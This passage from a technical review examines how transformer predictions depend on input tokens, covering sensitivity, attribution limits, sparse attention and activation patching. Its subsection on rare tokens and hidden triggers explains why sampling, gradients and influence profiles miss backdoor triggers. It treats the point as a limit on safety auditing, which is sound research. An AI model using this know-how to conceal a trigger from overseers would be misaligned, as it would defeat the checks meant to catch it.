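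Bhattamishra and colleagues deny that the low-sensitivity bias directly explains transformers' success on juntas. They also found that transformers did not consistently end up less sensitive than LSTMs on real text, which they tested with two collections of film reviews.

Hahn and Rofin explain why sensitive functions are hard to reach by changing all the parameters of a transformer by a tiny random amount. For outputs of ±1 and very long inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the number of bits n. For the parity of all n bits, this ratio is 1, which is the squared change when an output of ±1 becomes 0 and no longer gives an answer. Parameters that compute such a function are therefore isolated, since nearly every step away from them destroys the function. For the parity of 8 bits out of 256, the ratio is only 0.03, so the bound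 hardly restricts functions that depend on few bits.

### Low sensitivity does not mean few tokens

A preference for low sensitivity differs from a preference for depending on few tokens, because the mean of all the bits has very low average sensitivity but depends on every bit.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replace the average with a count of the inputs on which no single bit flip changes the output. They prove that a transformer with randomly chosen parameters almost surely has many such inputs once the inputs are long enough. A function with no such inputs therefore occupies zero volume in parameter space. This rules out full parity, but it also rules out every sparse parity and the function FIRST, which returns the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output.

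| Function of 100 bits | Bits it depends on | Average sensitivity | Inputs on which no flip matters | Learned in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | none | yes |
| Majority | 100 | 8 | 84% | yes |
| Parity | 100 | 100 | none | no |

In the experiments, every transformer that Kövér and colleagues trained on FIRST at a length of 100 learned it perfectly. Strictly speaking this does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to sufficiently long inputs and does not say how long. Attention shows why the length matters. Suppose the first token's score is 10 higher than every other token's. With 256 tokens it receives

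$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+255} \approx 99\%$$

of the attention, but with a million tokens it receives only about 2 percent. A transformer with fixed parameters can thus read one particular token very well at practical lengths and fail at extreme ones. Hahn and Rofin note that scores which grow with the logarithm of the length avoid the problem, and that older theories wrongly predicted that FIRST would be difficult.

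So the theorem cannot explain why a model with 256 tokens would be junta-like. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because it rules out the simplest juntas in the long run but does not rule out the majority function on all bits.

Sparse parities also make the low-sensitivity explanation less convincing. The parity of 5 bits out of 100 depends on far fewer bits than the majority of all 100 and has a lower average sensitivity. Yet transformers learn the majority easily, while sparse parities followed the pattern of full parity in Kövér and colleagues' experiments. Bhattamishra and colleagues also failed to get good results on parities of 5 bits out of 100.

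A simpler reason that transformers learn majority more easily than parity is that each bit of a majority helps predict the output by itself, so a network can improve gradually. In a parity, a bit doesn't help until the network uses all the others. How easily transformers learn a function may depend more on whether single bits help predict its output than on its sensitivity or the number of relevant bits.

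### Juntas learned from noisy inputs

Errors in training data can make a model depend on fewer tokens. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit in the training data has a chance p of being flipped. When a learner sees three 1s, the chance that none of them was flipped is $(1-p)^3$. If p exceeds 21 percent, this is less than half, so the best predictor for the noisy data always answers "no" and ignores all three bits, even though the true rule depends on all of them.

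In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this by generating 3,200 random juntas with 5 to 8 relevant bits and training transformers on inputs with flipped bits but correct labels. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but mostly failed on clean ones, because they had not learned the true function. For all 3,200 juntas, the best predictor for noisy inputs was no more sensitive than the true function.

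Transformers did succeed on sparse parities and on majorities of an odd number of bits, where the true function is also the best predictor on noisy inputs. Researchers often test transformers on these functions, which makes learning juntas look easier than it is.

Most of the failures can be explained without any special bias in transformers. If a simpler function predicts the training data better, any successful learner should learn it. To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues built a function for which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on noisy inputs. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. They could find the true rule only when an extra training term rewarded sensitivity at the right strength.

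This result is better evidence for a bias in training than the comparison of random networks, because the two rules fit the data about equally well. However, it comes from one specially built function, and the effect needs high noise. Published text rarely has a fifth of its words replaced at random, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that natural data may not contain enough noise. The relevant noise in language could be something else, such as the many ways to phrase the same thing, but they did not test that.

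### What the text requires

The third possibility is that most predictions in ordinary text need few tokens, and the model has learned this. A reader can guess the word after "the United States of" without seeing the earlier pages. The results on minimal context length fit this explanation well, since the last 96 tokens were enough for at least three quarters of the confident, correct predictions. Bhattamishra and colleagues similarly point out that the sentiment of a text often depends on a few words.

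But those results come from trained transformers, so they show only that nearby text is enough for the model. This could be because language is predictable from nearby text or because the model is poor at using the rest. A fairer test would compare different kinds of models, or people, on the same predictions with short and long contexts. If all of them gained little from the longer context, the explanation would be that language is predictable from nearby text.

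Language also explains the last token's influence better than the first token's. Neighbouring words depend strongly on each other, which is a clear reason for the last token to matter. Language explains the first token's influence only if the input starts where a document starts, with a title or a name. If researchers cut 256 tokens from the middle of a document, the first one is an arbitrary word, and nothing about language makes it more useful than the second.

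The positional profile persists when the text is scrambled, so the grammar of that particular text cannot be causing it, but the language the model was trained on still could be. A model that learned to weight nearby words heavily because they were useful in billions of training sentences may keep doing so when the text is nonsense.

Wu and colleagues' small networks are the most direct evidence that data can shape the profile. The networks developed a U-shaped accuracy curve when the useful items in training were at the two ends, but not when they were equally likely to be in any position. Natural text could have the same effect, but the networks' inputs were lists of eight items, which are very different from natural text.

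### Separating the three causes

To separate the causes, one would train the same small transformer on different kinds of data and measure its influence profile before and after training. One should measure influence by replacing whole tokens, and sort the tokens by influence within each prediction before averaging.

Comparing models with and without a causal mask tests the effect of the architecture. If a peak at the first token exists before training, remains after training on every kind of data, and is missing in the model without the mask, the mask would have to be the cause. Either both models should have special symbols or neither should.

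To test whether language causes the preference for nearby tokens, one would compare models trained on ordinary text with models trained on artificial text in which the useful tokens are equally likely to be at any distance. Predictions in the artificial text should depend on the same number of tokens as a chosen set of predictions in ordinary text. If the preference appears only after training on ordinary text, language is the cause. If it appears after training on either kind of text, the architecture or the training method must contribute.

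To test whether a transformer tends to learn the rule that uses fewer tokens, a researcher needs training data that two rules predict equally well. For example, one token in each text could always equal the majority vote of 51 others, and the next token could depend on that value. A model could then predict the next token either by reading the single token or by counting the votes. At test time, the researcher makes the two disagree and sees which one the model follows. Training a separate model on the votes alone would show whether it can learn to count them.

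If the model follows the single token, the reason could be a preference for few tokens or for low sensitivity, because the single token has an average sensitivity of 1 and the vote about 5.7. A second version could separate these explanations by setting the parity of three tokens against the majority of seven others. The parity uses fewer tokens but has a higher average sensitivity, 3 compared with about 2.2. If the model followed the parity, that would be strong evidence that it prefers few tokens. A choice of the majority would be harder to interpret, because the model might only have found it easier to learn.

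## What input and output measurements leave unexplained

If every method so far agreed that the same ten tokens determine a prediction, we would know which tokens to check. We would still not know how the model combines them, where it stores their information while computing the answer, or how it responds to tokens that none of the tests included.

### One function, many computations

Programs can compute the parity of eight bits in several ways. One multiplies the bits one after another, another multiplies them in pairs and then combines the results, and a third counts the −1s and checks whether the count is odd. All three return the same output for every input, so they have the same influences, Fourier coefficients, noise stability and sufficient subsets. An experiment that only changes the bits and records the output can't distinguish them.

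Looking inside a network does not always show which algorithm it uses either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. It found 85 circuits (parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output) that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the activity of a circuit's neurons fitted 535.8 different ways of assigning logic gates to them. Such assignments can describe different algorithms. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one bit is 1, but not both" or as "only the first bit is 1, or only the second", which take different intermediate steps.

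Some of these differences are harmless, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The networks are also tiny. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, while training one network on several logic gates at once lowered it. Language models are large and learn many tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model.

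Circuits with different connections can also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model reads "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict "D". It used common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

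Input measurements can still distinguish computations that give different outputs on some input. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule is to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and the other is to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Replacing the earlier answer would change the output only under the copying rule. A test like this is enough to tell whether a model took a fact from a document or from memory, which is what matters to many users.

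### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

An attribution method gives each input feature a score for one particular prediction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the scores from many popular methods cannot be relied on to answer even simple questions about the output, such as whether it would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly.

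The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, much as conductance does.

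In a model f with one feature, whose value is 1 and whose baseline is 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). One possible f rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that interval and keeps rising, while another rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, falls back to 1 and keeps falling. Both give the feature a score of 1, but a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

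Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions to extend this to many features. The feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior farther away, which ordinary neural networks can do. Then every test that uses only the scores satisfies

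$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behavior when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it detects nothing when the behavior is absent. Tossing a coin without looking at the model does equally well. The proof uses continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues state that it also holds for discrete features with more than a few values, which would include tokens.

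Both probabilities are worst cases over all models in the class, so the theorem shows that misleading models exist but not that trained transformers are among them. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. These results suggest that the problem also occurs in trained networks, though none of the datasets contained text.

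The theorem does not apply to most of the measurements in the earlier sections. A plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it identifies whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. In their experiments it did much better than chance on some tabular datasets, but not on images. They also recommend running the model many times. Replacing tokens and running the model again is a test of this kind. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs give a more than 90 percent chance of detecting whether a 5 percent change in the features moves the output by more than 1 percent, provided the output cannot change too steeply.

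Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a text gives a date twice, and two equally accurate models use it differently: one relies on the first mention and the other on the second. A faithful ranking has to change between the models, so it isn't stable. Leaving the two mentions unranked avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete.

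*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail when the features are correlated, even for very simple functions, but that scores for groups of features can work. For the date, this would mean scoring both mentions together, much as Yuan and colleagues did when they covered every copy of a fact.

### Positions that store information

A full stop has almost no meaning of its own, but after a few layers its position can hold a summary of the sentence before it. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* with short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They trained GPT-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

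One study tested the role of punctuation one layer at a time. It set the model's vectors to zero at every full stop and question mark to test whether punctuation was necessary, and kept only those vectors to test whether it was sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's.

Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which by itself was both necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. But the example puzzles end with the question mark, and GPT-2 computes its answer from the last position, so the last layers would have to collect the information there whatever the symbol. The models may also differ partly because their answers come from different positions.

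The full stops are better evidence of storage. They were necessary in GPT-2's layers 0 to 4, although they come well before the answer. In another experiment, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with the one from a different puzzle, then asked about a fact in that other puzzle. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that followed the other puzzle rose from just over 20 percent to about 60 percent at layer 4, then fell back to 20. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was hardly any in Gemma. In DeepSeek and GPT-2, at least, the full stop seems to hold the content of its sentence for a short time.

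In GPT-2, restoring the vectors at other positions could also make a sufficient set insufficient. In layer 4, the question mark was enough when every other vector was zero. As Chauhan and colleagues restored more of the other positions, accuracy fell gradually, and it was low when they had restored everything except the full stops. They attribute the fall to dilution of the question mark's information.

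Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, found a similar kind of storage in prompts with worked examples. Each prompt had four correctly labelled texts, followed by a new text to classify. They divided the tokens of the examples into content words, stopwords (mainly punctuation and conjunctions) and template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:". In the first experiment, they let the model process the whole prompt but blocked attention from the new text to one type of token. In the second, they deleted those tokens from the prompt. They kept the labels visible in both experiments.

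| Average accuracy (%) | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| New text cannot attend to content words | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 80.1 |
| Content words deleted | 44.3 | 54.9 | 65.1 | 70.4 |

In Llama 33B, blocking the new text's attention to the examples' content words lowered performance by 1.5 percentage points, while blocking its attention to the template tokens lowered it by 32.7. Deleting the content words lowered performance by 11.2 points, so the model did use them, but mostly through other positions that had already collected their information. Measuring only what the new text attends to would therefore greatly understate how much the examples' content matters.

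The template tokens store information, but their wording, or at least their familiar role in a prompt, also matters. When Bai and colleagues replaced them with random strings, using the same strings in every example, accuracy fell from 81.6 to 68.2 percent in Llama 33B and from 74.8 to 15.5 percent in Llama 7B. The effect of blocking tokens also differs between models. In Gemma-3 4B, accuracy was 81 percent with the template tokens blocked and 86 percent with the content words blocked, a far smaller gap than in the Llama models.

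Deleting a content word from the input removes its information before the model can copy it anywhere. This is a reason to prefer changing the input over changing the model's internals when testing which words an answer depends on. But the deletion's effect on the output cannot show where the model would have stored the information.

### The surprise can appear at a later word

The same difficulty affects *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models respond to the right words. It compared pairs of prompts that differ only in a few pivotal tokens, such as "with a green chair" and "who had a green chair", and calculated how much of the difference in perplexity arose at those tokens. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probability to the words that actually occur.

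In four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the pivotal tokens explained at most half of the difference in two tests of grammar and one of stereotypes. Prins and colleagues write in summary that linguistically important tokens never fully explain the shifts, but in their test of ambiguous sentences the pivotal tokens sometimes explained the whole difference. Their measure, as they describe it, averages over the pivotal tokens, so two tokens that each explain half of the difference would together score 50 percent.

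The results from Prins and colleagues are good evidence that the effect of a pivotal word spreads over the text after it, but weak evidence for their conclusion that the models rely on cues other than the expected ones. Perplexity at a word measures how surprising the word is after the preceding text, not which earlier word made it surprising. The two prompts differ only in the pivotal tokens, so any difference at later words must ultimately come from those tokens. If "The table thanked Mary" makes a model less sure of the rest of the sentence, part of the effect will appear at "Mary" and the full stop. Prins and colleagues did find part of the difference at full stops.

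### Attending to few positions

Some current models attend to only a small part of a long text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one such design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each layer, a small network called the lightning indexer scores all tokens before the current position, and the model attends only to the k tokens with the highest scores. According to *IndexCache* (2026), k is 2,048 and each layer makes its own selection. The newer models GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 use the same method, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026).

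In a text of 100,000 tokens, each position therefore attends to about 2 percent of the others in any one layer. The rest get a weight of exactly zero, unlike in ordinary attention. This seems to guarantee that the output depends on few tokens.

Attending to few positions does not mean that the output depends on few tokens, because after the first layer a position can hold information from more than its own token. Suppose a text has 256 tokens and every position attends to just two positions per layer, with equal weights. One is always the position itself. The other is one step back in the first layer, two steps back in the second, then four, and so on up to 128 steps in the eighth. After one layer, the last position contains the average of the last two tokens, and after two layers the average of the last four. After eight layers it contains the average of all 256, so it depends equally on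 every token even though each position attended to only two positions per layer.

If each position attends to 2,048 positions per layer, two layers allow more than four million routes back to the input, though many of these will lead to the same tokens. *Multi-layer Indexer* reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping positions, which slows the spread of information. But even if a position attends to the same 2,048 positions in every layer, each of those attends to its own selection, which can bring in information from other tokens.

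The indexer adds another kind of dependence because it has to score every token to find the best 2,048. Replacing an unselected token with a more relevant one could bring the new token into the selection and push another out. Unselected tokens therefore affect the output a little like the address bits, by helping to determine which tokens the model attends to. Gradients would miss this effect because the gradient through attention is zero for an unselected token.

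Sparse attention is still informative. If no later position selects a token in any layer, that token's content cannot reach the answer through attention, and the token can affect the answer only by influencing which tokens are selected. However, sparse attention would change nothing for the 256-token inputs of Haris and colleagues, because all 256 positions fit within the selection limit of 2,048.

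### Few components or few tokens

A prediction can also depend on few parts of the model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and counted the components that account for each prediction. The model has 46,080 components, each of which is either one unit in the small networks that process each position or one of the 64 channels in an attention head. Each component raises or lowers the score of the predicted token. In the median case, the 53 largest contributions added up to 90 percent of the net total of all contributions.

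The number of components counted depends heavily on whether we use the net total. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score, a hundred others add 1 each, and another hundred subtract 1 each. The net total is 10, and the first component alone accounts for all of it. If we ignore the signs, the total is 210, and it takes 180 components to reach 90 percent. Ignoring the signs in Oskin's model raised the count from 53 to 23,971.

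Oskin then removed components and found that removing the top 13 was enough to change the median prediction. A search also found sets of about eight components that still produced the same token when Oskin set all other components at that position to zero. Eight random components never did. Several such sets can exist for one prediction. When Oskin started the search from two different points, a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common.

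These numbers do not limit how many tokens the prediction depends on. Oskin removed components only at the position that makes the prediction and left the others intact. A single attention channel can read an average over the whole preceding text, so in the eight-layer example above, information from all 256 tokens could pass through one of the eight channels. Conversely, a model could use thousands of components to process a single token.

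The count of 53 covers only predictions with a probability of at least 30 percent, and it measures only what components write directly to the output. Tracing those components' inputs back through the model brings in 1 to 3 percent of all components. A small count does not mean the model is good, since Oskin's worst training run produced a model in which one component accounted for 90 percent of the prediction.

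One could connect the two kinds of sparsity by keeping only the eight components at the last position and replacing the text's tokens one at a time. This would show how many tokens affect the prediction through those components.

### Rare tokens and hidden triggers

Suppose a model behaves normally unless one particular token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, appears at position 40. If we replace the token at that position at random, we insert the trigger about once in 50,000 attempts, so the position's influence is about 0.00002. That is 1/200 of the influence of a data bit in the address function, even though the trigger flips the output whenever it appears there.

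A function that ignores position 40 would agree with this model on 99.998 percent of random inputs. It would be an excellent approximation by the usual definition, but it would miss the only behavior that a safety check is meant to find. Averages also obscure the rare cases in which a distant word determines the output, as in Sheriff's worst cases.

Taking more samples helps only slowly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if an event is much rarer than 1 in n, its estimated frequency from n random samples is almost always zero. Such a test cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. If each token is replaced 50 times, as suggested earlier for checking gradients, the chance of inserting the trigger at position 40 is about one in a thousand.

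Testing every single-token change is possible in a small model, at almost 13 million runs per text. Testing for a two-token trigger is impractical, because a 256-token text has 32,640 pairs of positions, each with about 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens. Changing one token at a time in an ordinary text would never activate such a trigger, so its measured influence would be exactly zero.

Gradients can miss a hidden trigger because its embedding may be far from the embeddings of all the tokens in the text. An influence profile with no suspicious peaks is therefore no evidence that a model lacks such a trigger, no matter how many ordinary texts are averaged.

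Searching for the trigger is better than sampling at random, but it can also fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers outputs with probabilities of about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest of these, a method that searches possible inputs often finds none that produces the output, so it estimates the probability as zero.

Information from inside the model can guide the search. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many texts in parallel and regularly shift effort to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in a specified failure, which they judge from the model's internal representations. Their estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling. But they looked for rare outputs, not rare inputs, and they knew which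 failure they were looking for, whereas someone checking for a hidden trigger may know neither the trigger nor its effect.

Measurements on a single input are much more useful once the trigger has appeared. If a model has just given a strange answer, replacing each token of the prompt in turn would reveal a one-token trigger, because the answer would return to normal when the trigger was replaced. The attacks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues traced to planted instructions are an example. Such measurements can therefore help investigate an incident, but they are a poor way to certify that none will happen.

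### Choosing where to look inside the model

To find out how a model uses a token, researchers often use activation patching, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe in three steps.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a changed prompt that lacks the relevant information.
3. Repeat one of the runs, but swap in a vector from the other run at one place in the model, and see how the output changes.

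The second step requires knowing which information is relevant, and input measurements can show this. If replacing "France" with "Spain" changes the answer and replacing the other words does not, the original prompt and the "Spain" version are a good pair to compare. In a model with a causal mask, the vectors before "France" are identical in both runs, so only the positions from "France" onward need testing. If "France" is token 240 of 256, that leaves 17 positions, which in a 12-layer model means 204 places to test instead of 3,072.

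A test should cover all 17 positions, not just those that rank high in an influence profile, because the information from "France" may have moved to a comma after it by a later layer. Swapping vectors layer by layer would show when the information leaves the position of "France" and when it reaches the end of the text.

Gradients can shorten the list further. Several methods use them to estimate the effect of each connection inside a model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite one as having the best average result on a benchmark for finding circuits. These estimates can miss a connection for the same reasons that gradients miss the address bits, so some low-ranked connections are worth patching too.
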